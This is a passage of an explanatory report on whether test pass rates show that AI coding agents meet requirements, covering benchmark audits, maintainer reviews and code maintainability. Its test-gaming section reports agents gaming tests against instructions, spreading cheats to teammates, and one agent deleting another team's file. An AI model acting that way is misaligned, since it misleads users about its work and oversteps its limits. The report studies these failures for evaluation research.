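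The researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because even with the issue, the reference patch and an exact example of the difference, they couldn't tell what the software should have done. The 77 patches came from a suspicious group, so these proportions don't apply to all 877. The 594 patches without any warning may still be incorrect, because neither method can detect every fault.

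### False acceptance and false rejection

False acceptance makes a pass rate too high, and false rejection makes it too low. These errors can cancel out in the total even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

In the ten-requirement example, suppose one test also requires a particular wording that nobody asked for, and 73 percent of the deliveries that would otherwise pass happen to use it. The pass rate falls from 48 to 35 percent, which matches the share of deliveries that meet the whole specification. However, the tests wrongly accept about 9 percent of all deliveries and wrongly reject another 9 percent, so nearly one verdict in five is wrong.

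Adding tests until fewer bad patches pass is therefore not enough. For a fixed set of patches, an extra test can never increase the number that pass. It can remove false acceptances, but it can also add false rejections. Wu and colleagues give an example from SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers checked their additions and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests. The strengthened suite then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent, though some of those rejections may also be wrong.

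Even a perfect set of tests would not determine whether a project should accept a patch, because maintainers may reject it for reasons that no test covers.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

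The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. In 18.8 percent, they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention, and 5.1 percent had other problems.

In one example, the issue called for adding type information to the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears only in the reference patch. A solution that drew the diagrams correctly but had no function of that name failed with an import error before the tests checked any diagrams.

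In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, a developer fixed three problems with one function in a single pull request. The benchmark's description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given and failed because they had not fixed the other two.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and deliberately chose ones that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500, and the other 362 tasks were not audited. The selection also made the audit much better at finding false rejections than false acceptances, because tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and were unlikely to be in the sample. PatchDiff has the opposite bias, since it examined only patches that had passed.

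OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark it had recommended. The audit had three steps:

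1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts at each of the 731 public tasks. It marked 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each of the 286 tasks several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell whether a competent developer could have worked out an unstated requirement. A researcher then made the final decision.
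3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they looked at the filter's analysis.

The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, which is 27.4 percent of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. They found mainly four kinds of flaw:

- **Overly strict tests** require implementation details that the description doesn't specify, so they reject working solutions.
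- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete solutions.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Only low-coverage tests directly cause false acceptance. The other three flaws mostly cause false rejection. Two of those three are faults in the task description, so repairing them means changing the description rather than the tests. The Pylint task, for example, would become fair if its description named the required function.

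The engineers and the agent-assisted review disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers saw these as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. A missing test may be harder for an AI reviewer to notice than an unreasonable one, since nothing visibly fails.

The estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two results. It could be too low, because neither group of reviewers examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be too high if the engineers looked harder for faults in tasks they knew to be suspect. Still, two largely separate reviews reached similar totals, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. A few overly strict reviewers are therefore unlikely to explain the problem.

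OpenAI, which withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, attributes many of the flaws in such benchmarks to their reuse of old pull requests. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length, so the issue text may not contain everything they agreed on. Developers also write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and have no reason to make them accept every other solution.

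### What an 80.3 percent pass rate implies

If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed some of the broken ones. Of the 731 public tasks, 80.3 percent is 587. About 219 tasks are broken and 512 are sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, the other 75 passes must come from broken tasks. In percentage points:

80.3 − 70 = 10.3

At least 10.3 points of the score, or about one pass in eight, therefore come from broken tasks. That minimum falls to 7.7 points with the agent-assisted review's figure of 27.4 percent broken tasks and rises to 14.4 points with the engineers' figure of 34.1 percent.

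If the model also passed all the broken tasks, only 50.3 points would come from sound tasks, a pass rate of 72 percent on those tasks. Its pass rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 72 to 100 percent, so differences of a few points between models on this benchmark mean little.

By the same reasoning, much of the progress is real. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the later score of 80.3 percent, so at least 50.3 points came from sound tasks. Even if the whole earlier score of 23.3 percent came from sound tasks, models gained at least 27 points on them in eight months.

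When a task's tests cover too little, an incomplete patch is enough to pass. When they are too strict, a model may still pass because it uses the required function name by chance or follows the project's naming conventions.

A model may also pass the tests because it has memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Memorised details help most on tasks with unstated requirements, where skill alone is not enough. OpenAI found memorisation rarer and less severe on SWE-Bench Pro, so guessing and weak tests may explain more of the passes there.

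A model that passes a broken task because it happens to use the right function name may also have written a complete and correct solution. The passes that make up the 10.3 points are therefore poor evidence, though some of them are correct.

### From program repair to coding agents

Researchers met the same problem in automated program repair, long before coding agents. Early systems such as GenProg generated many variants of a faulty program and looked for one that passed the tests. Wu and colleagues report that when Qi and his co-authors reran archived patches, they found some that passed the tests but broke the program's functions. Others had never properly passed, because the software that ran the tests was faulty. One setup used the repaired program to help evaluate its own test results.

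Researchers call a patch overfitted when it passes the tests that guided the repair but doesn't meet the program's wider requirements. Smith and colleagues measured this by using one set of tests to guide the repair and a separate set to evaluate the patch. Patches guided by stronger tests did better on the separate set. Novice human programmers also wrote overfitted patches in the study, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

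Long and Rinard studied the patches that two repair systems could generate, and found that incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When they let the systems consider more kinds of patch, the systems found fewer correct repairs, because they often reached a wrong patch that passed the tests before they reached a correct one. Similarly, when a coding agent submits the best of many attempts, making more attempts raises its chance of finding a correct patch, but also its chance of finding one that exploits a gap in the tests.

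Human review did not fully settle which patches were correct. In a study by Le and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62 percent. The developers didn't work on the projects being patched, so maintainers might have agreed more often.

SWE-bench had the same weaknesses on a larger scale. *SWE-bench+*, as summarised in *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026), examined patches by an early agent that used GPT-4. In 32.7 percent of the agent's successes, the issue or its comments had revealed the solution, and another 31.1 percent had passed weak tests. Excluding these cases lowered the agent's pass rate from 12.5 to 4.0 percent.

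In 2025, Yu and colleagues developed UTBoost, which uses a language model to generate extra tests. They found 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. These errors had inflated every system's score, and correcting them changed 18 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified one.

Some of the errors came from the program that reads the test output, not from missing tests. UTBoost also repaired that program, and Wu and colleagues report that this alone changed the outcome for 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

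By November 2026, studies had reported many error rates that could not be sensibly compared, because some were calculated from all patches, some from patches that had passed their tests, and others only from suspicious patches. Wu and colleagues therefore did not calculate an average when they examined 33 studies and evaluations. They proposed that every claim about a patch's correctness should record five things, which the table lists with examples from the studies above.

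| Dimension | What to record | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and what the agent saw while it worked | An agent can fit its patch to a test it has seen |
| Behavioural scope | Which behaviours and inputs the tests cover | The developers' full test suites exposed 68 faulty patches that had passed the benchmark |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from | Pylint's tests required a function name from the reference patch |
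| Execution integrity | Which tests ran, and how the grader handled errors and skipped tests | Repairing the program that reads test output changed verdicts in UTBoost |
| Label adjudication | Who made the final judgement, and which cases remained unclear | PatchDiff's researchers could not decide on 51 of 77 patches |

Strength in one dimension doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a newly written hidden test prevents a model from remembering the answer but may still require an arbitrary function name. Wu and colleagues used published results and did not rerun the systems. No one has yet measured whether their framework leads to better decisions about patches. So far, it is mainly useful for showing which published figures measure different things.

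### When an agent's own tests pass

Coding agents usually run tests while they work, and may write new ones. Testing can expose mistakes, but an agent that misunderstands a request may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. If the accountant uses "the orders of a month" to mean orders placed in that month, but the agent takes it to mean orders shipped, the tests it writes will pass even though the export is wrong.

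Wu and colleagues measured how often this kind of agreement misleads in an experiment on 449 repair tasks. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, wrote the patches, and another AI system wrote tests for them. Each model then revised its patches using the test results. The table compares the patches that passed the AI-written tests before and after this revision.

| Model | Passed the AI-written tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
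|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The revision raised the number of Claude patches that passed both the visible and the hidden tests from 179 to 187, and the number of GPT-4o patches that did so from 118 to 127. On the visible tests alone, the improvement looked more than twice as large. Each model gained 22 patches that passed them, but more than half of that gain came from patches that failed the hidden tests.

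Tests from the project's own suite are not fully reliable either. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied 893 runs in which tests passed while Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, worked on SWE-bench Verified. In 52 percent of these runs, the agent had run tests from the file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 28 percent of those patches still failed the hidden tests. The failure rate was 40 percent when the agent had run other tests from the project.

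An agent can run the right test file and still not learn whether its code does what was asked, because it has the project's old version of that file. The grader adds the new tests only after the agent has finished. The older tests can show that existing features still work, but they may not check the requested change.

Further work seldom corrected these patches. In one of the two agent programs that Yang and colleagues tested, 25 to 34 percent of the runs in which tests passed had, at that point, a patch that failed the hidden tests. Only 2 to 6 percent later reached a patch that passed them.

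Some of the 28 percent may be correct patches that SWE-bench Verified wrongly rejects, since OpenAI found faults in its tests. The researchers also did not evaluate the strongest commercial models, which may choose better tests. The result is still a good reason not to treat an agent's report that "all tests pass" as proof that it has finished the task.

### Test gaming

Unlike test gaming, the failures described so far can happen to an agent that is honestly trying to do the task. Researchers usually discuss test gaming as a form of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

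The ten-requirement example shows how optimising for the tests widens the gap between test results and requirement fulfilment. The agent passes the tests 48 percent of the time and meets the whole specification 35 percent of the time, a gap of 13 percentage points. Now suppose it honestly revises its work until all seven tested requirements are met, without affecting the other three. It then always passes the tests and meets all ten requirements 73 percent of the time (0.9^3). The gap has grown to 27 points, even though the user is much better off.

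If the agent instead games every test it would have failed, it also passes every time. But its software still meets the whole specification only 35 percent of the time, so the gap is now 65 points. Both agents have a pass rate of 100 percent, so we can't tell them apart by that score.

Training can encourage models to game tests. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. If passing a test earns the reward, training reinforces a trick that passes just as it would a real solution. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that current agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes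 despite instructions not to.

Gaming is also hard to measure. Efroni warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and uses tasks with built-in loopholes so that a program can detect when an agent exploits them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. These positions are compatible because the difficult cases are those where it is unclear whether the agent exploited a test or misunderstood the task.

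ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, avoids much of this uncertainty by using tests that contradict the specification. No solution can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have broken the specification. A higher pass rate is therefore worse, and an agent that always follows the specification scores zero.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Rates also differed between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

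Faisal explains that the company's figures include test gaming as well as cases in which an agent oversteps a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. So the 62.8 percent is not the share of coding tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash would game the tests. But the differences between models are so large that the same pass rate may be much weaker evidence for one than for another.

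Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using the approach of ImpossibleBench. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

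When agents worked alone, 7 percent broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of all submissions, 33 percent broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not given it.

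When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even in one experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Agents may have learned from the record what the team tolerated, but they could also see a method that worked, even when it was marked "rejected".

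Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread. After three further rounds, 12 percent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30 percent in networks without them.

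Every problem in the experiments had a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary projects. Models also differed greatly. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For models that copy each other, the cheating rate measured when agents work alone may be far below the rate when they work in a team.

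## Would the people who maintain a project accept AI code that passes the tests?

Maintainers would often reject such code, at least from the models of 2024 and 2025. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for how often they reject human code. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem. Others worked but ignored the project's conventions, which are requirements that tests rarely cover.

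### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. The code came from GPT-5 and four Claude models: 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet.

The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before the fix. Maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may still have guessed some of them, since AI code often has a recognisable style and they might have remembered a change their project had merged.

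Two of METR's choices favoured the agents. The researchers removed leftover debugging files from the patches, and they asked maintainers not to object to missing tests.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed them. METR used the other 31 patches, which covered 27 issues, to check this assumption, and maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. But this sample was small and not random. OpenAI found overly narrow tests in many of the tasks its own model struggled with, so METR's figures might slightly understate how many patches maintainers would accept.

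### Adjusting for strict reviewers

A maintainer may also refuse good code. To measure how often this happened, METR included 47 of the human-written reference patches, which the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of them. METR then adjusted each model's result:

1. Take the share of tasks on which the model's patch passed the tests and the maintainer accepted it. Suppose this is 34 percent.
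2. Divide it by the 68 percent for human patches, which gives 34 / 68 = 50 percent.
3. Compare the result with the model's pass rate. The pass rate stays as it is, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error (the uncertainty from the limited sample) of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average pass rate of about 58 percent, and an acceptance rate of about 23 percent before the adjustment and 33 percent after it. Maintainers therefore refused about six in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as roughly half.

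Dividing by 68 percent gives the right answer if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted figure overstates the models' performance. METR's standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 percent. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the average gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but reporting it as 24.2 points overstates how precisely it is known.

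The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, one person's strictness could explain much of the difference between projects.

### Why maintainers refused working and non-working code

The reasons for refusal correspond to different kinds of requirement.

| Main reason | What the maintainer found | Requirement involved |
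|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch has bugs or does not resolve the issue | Mostly stated in the issue |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something outside the issue | Implicit: no regressions |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores project standards | Implicit, or only a preference |

Only refusals over broken core functionality clearly show that a patch failed to meet a stated requirement. METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to such failures, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal, so the count of quality problems leaves out badly written patches that also didn't work.

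Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus barely raised the acceptance rate, but it produced working code of poor quality on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did. The acceptance rate counts both a patch that only needs tidying and one that doesn't work as rejections, although the first is far more useful.

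METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, shows in more detail what tidying involves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that could be merged unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one still had a fault in its core functionality.

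One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed the maintainers' 26 test cases, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one. But it was longer, repeated checks, and counted characters with new code although the project already had a function for that. The reviewer estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. The average estimate for patches that passed the tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original maintainers had needed for a task. The agent had therefore done much of the work, even though its acceptance rate was zero.

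These reviewers were researchers, not maintainers, and they knew that AI had written the code. The human solutions also averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The two acceptance rates are therefore not comparable.

### One attempt, and no model from 2026

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated checks that projects normally run on each pull request, which made the reviews less realistic.

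METR found only weak evidence that acceptance improves more slowly than pass rates. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed.

The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has argued that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, models would reach 50 minutes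 by the maintainers' standard 8 to 16 months after Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, which was released in September 2025. METR's data can't establish whether acceptance has improved that quickly.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the blind review with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks in which experts write down in advance what a maintainer would insist on. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build it, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the other criteria affect the scores of patches that meet every blocker.

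On the harder version in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Kimi K3 17.7 percent. Since no patch can score above 100 percent, Opus 5.5 must have met every blocker in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts. That is a respectable result on large changes with short, informal instructions, but it isn't directly comparable with METR's 33 percent because the tasks are so different. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

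*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) graded 100 tasks from 87 projects using a similar system of blockers with partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. The tasks were again deliberately difficult. Written criteria are more consistent than live reviews, but they can't catch a fault that nobody foresaw.

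### How much of an agent's patch does the task need?

Maintainers in METR's study complained about verbose code, and longer patches take longer to review. But extra lines may be useful, so a line count alone can't show how much of a patch is surplus. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured the surplus by removing parts of patches and rerunning the tests. They studied 7,660 passing patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

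The method divides a patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. It removes one block, runs the task's tests, puts the block back and moves on to the next. A block is needed if the tests fail without it. In the researchers' example, a function crashes on an empty date, and an agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a log message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

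On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. Most of the difference came from tests, and outside test files the ratio was 1.09. The added tests were often useful, so a project that judged these patches by length would have penalized good tests. When the researchers planted small bugs in the code, the agents' tests caught 68 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for the existing tests in the same files.

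On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were not needed to pass the tests, compared with 14 percent in a developer's. These averages understate the share of unneeded code because a patch with only one block always counts as fully needed. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26 percent of the agents' blocks and 33 percent of the developers' were unneeded. On DeepSWE, the average per patch was about 20 percent for agents and 21 percent for developers.

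A code block that no test needs may still do something the user wants. The researchers therefore had an AI model write more inputs and compared how the program behaved with and without each such block. The table shows the average share of unneeded code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch under three definitions of "unneeded".

| A block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
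| makes a test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour the inputs revealed | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Agents look worse than developers only under the middle definition, which uses the developer's patch as the standard. A developer's block counts as needed if it changes behaviour in any way, while an agent's block must change behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch does. This is reasonable for finding changes that nobody asked for, but it gives developers an advantage. The safer conclusion is that agents and developers leave broadly similar amounts of unneeded code.

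Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers could examine, 89 percent changed what the program does, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. Reviewers therefore can't skip this code as harmless. In 45 percent of cases, the developer's program behaved like the agent's program without the block, which suggests that the agent added something nobody requested. In 36 percent, it behaved like the program with the block, so the agent probably did something right that the tests didn't check.

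Goel and colleagues replayed each agent's work and traced every unneeded block of code to the step that last changed it. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83 percent came from writing the fix and 11 percent from revising it. Only 154 came from debugging, which the researchers had expected to account for much of the unneeded code. An AI judge labelled the steps, and a second one agreed with it 84 percent of the time. The unneeded code therefore probably results from how models write fixes, and the researchers recommend removing such code from the models' training examples.

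Removing unneeded code afterwards only partly works. When the models reviewed their own patches, they removed 36 percent of the unneeded blocks (by the table's middle definition), but about a third of what they removed was needed. Automatically removing blocks that weren't needed to pass the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests caught 67 percent of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11 percent of the patches then failed the task's tests.

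Models with the same pass rate also leave different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded code blocks per task. Human reviewers have not yet judged the blocks, so it is unknown how many a maintainer would ask the agent to remove.

### Is maintainer approval only a matter of taste?

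The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. This might mean that approval depends on who reviews the code, and that a rejection is weak evidence of whether the software meets its requirements.

This objection has some merit, but the maintainers' other ratings weaken it. On average, they rated the human patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85 percent of those patches at 80 percent or higher. Their disagreements with the earlier decisions were mostly about finishing touches. Inconsistent reviewing also can't explain why the same maintainers, who didn't know whether a patch came from a human or an AI, rejected AI patches much more often. When METR counted any patch rated above 80 percent as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half of their pass rates.

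Many refusals over style also concern real requirements that nobody had written down. Lu and colleagues describe a task that asked for a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if the project later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of the long warning will go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker because the function was supposed to control how the program prints warnings.

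A maintainer's reason for rejecting code counts against an agent only if the agent could have found it, as with any unstated requirement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have found the existing character-counting function that it overlooked, but a reviewer who says "I would have written it differently" is only stating a preference. METR's "code quality" category contains both kinds of complaint, so METR's acceptance rates probably understate how often the agents met their requirements. Test pass rates overstate it, since they ignore conventions and miss some functional failures.

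Acceptance rates from live projects are harder to interpret than METR's, because maintainers also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents. They could attribute only 36 percent of the rejections to a visible failure by the agent. The project's workflow accounted for 31 percent, and the rest had no stated reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 600 rejections, of which 38 percent were pull requests that reviewers had abandoned and only 22 percent were due to the code. Outright distrust of AI seems to be rare. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found it in 0.2 percent of its cases, though this may be an undercount, because maintainers can ignore a pull request without giving a reason.

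Maintainers also accept code that doesn't do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make slow software faster. Projects merged 41 percent of the agents' fixes and 80 percent of those by humans. The researchers then timed 30 of the agents' merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The tests that came with the fixes often couldn't have revealed this, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code.

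## Does AI-assisted code cost more to maintain?

The evidence so far is mixed. Open-source projects that adopted AI tools ended up with more complex codebases and more warnings from automated checks, partly because they had more code. But in a randomised experiment, developers who extended AI-assisted code were not significantly slower than those who extended code written without AI.

### How researchers measure maintenance burden

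Maintenance burden is the effort people later spend correcting, extending or adapting existing code. Ideally, a study would compare the hours spent maintaining AI-assisted code with the hours the same features would have needed if written without AI. Researchers seldom have records of these hours, so they use indirect measures.

| Stand-in | What it counts | How it can differ from actual cost |
|---|---|---|
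| Duplication | Blocks of code that appear more than once | A copy costs little until somebody has to change every version of it |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and nesting that make code hard to follow | Some problems are complicated, and some complicated code never needs changing |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds without running the code | Some are false alarms, and an unused variable counts as much as a serious flaw |
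| Churn | Lines that somebody rewrites or deletes soon after they were added | Improvements and new requests also rewrite code |
| Time for a later change | How long another developer needs to extend the code | This is a real cost, but only of the one change the researchers chose |

In the shop example, delivery A duplicates the project's database query. If the shop changes how it stores orders, somebody will have to find and update both queries. Otherwise, the duplicate may add almost no work.

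### An experiment with later developers

The time for a later change is the closest of these measures to actual cost. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured it in what they describe as the first randomised trial on the maintainability of AI-assisted code. Their 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers, worked in two stages:

1. Seventy-six developers added a feature to a web application for finding recipes. Of these, 39 used AI assistants and 37 did not.
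2. Another 75 developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Forty of them worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

The median time for the second stage was 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI assistance. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost.

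The finished programs also scored about the same on CodeHealth, a scale from 1 to 10 on which code scores lower as a tool detects more known weaknesses in it. Programs that started from AI-assisted code averaged 8.49, and the others averaged 8.44. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth, but the time results don't depend on this score.

The trial is good evidence against a drastic rise in maintenance time but weak evidence against a modest one. With 75 developers, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a large difference and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second stage finished it, and the finishing times would not reveal whether people gave up more often on one kind of code. Developers in the first stage also worked with or without AI as they preferred, so somewhat different people wrote the two kinds of code.

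One participant's results show why code volume and code quality need separate measures. This developer pushed the AI as far as possible and added 10,788 lines, compared with a median of 123 in the AI group. About 90 percent of the added lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The resulting code had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first stage. CodeHealth is an average over files, so it doesn't fall just because there is more code to maintain.

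Borg and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, and most participants in the AI group used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The results may not hold for coding agents, which write more of the code with less supervision. The evidence on agents comes mainly from the histories of open-source projects.

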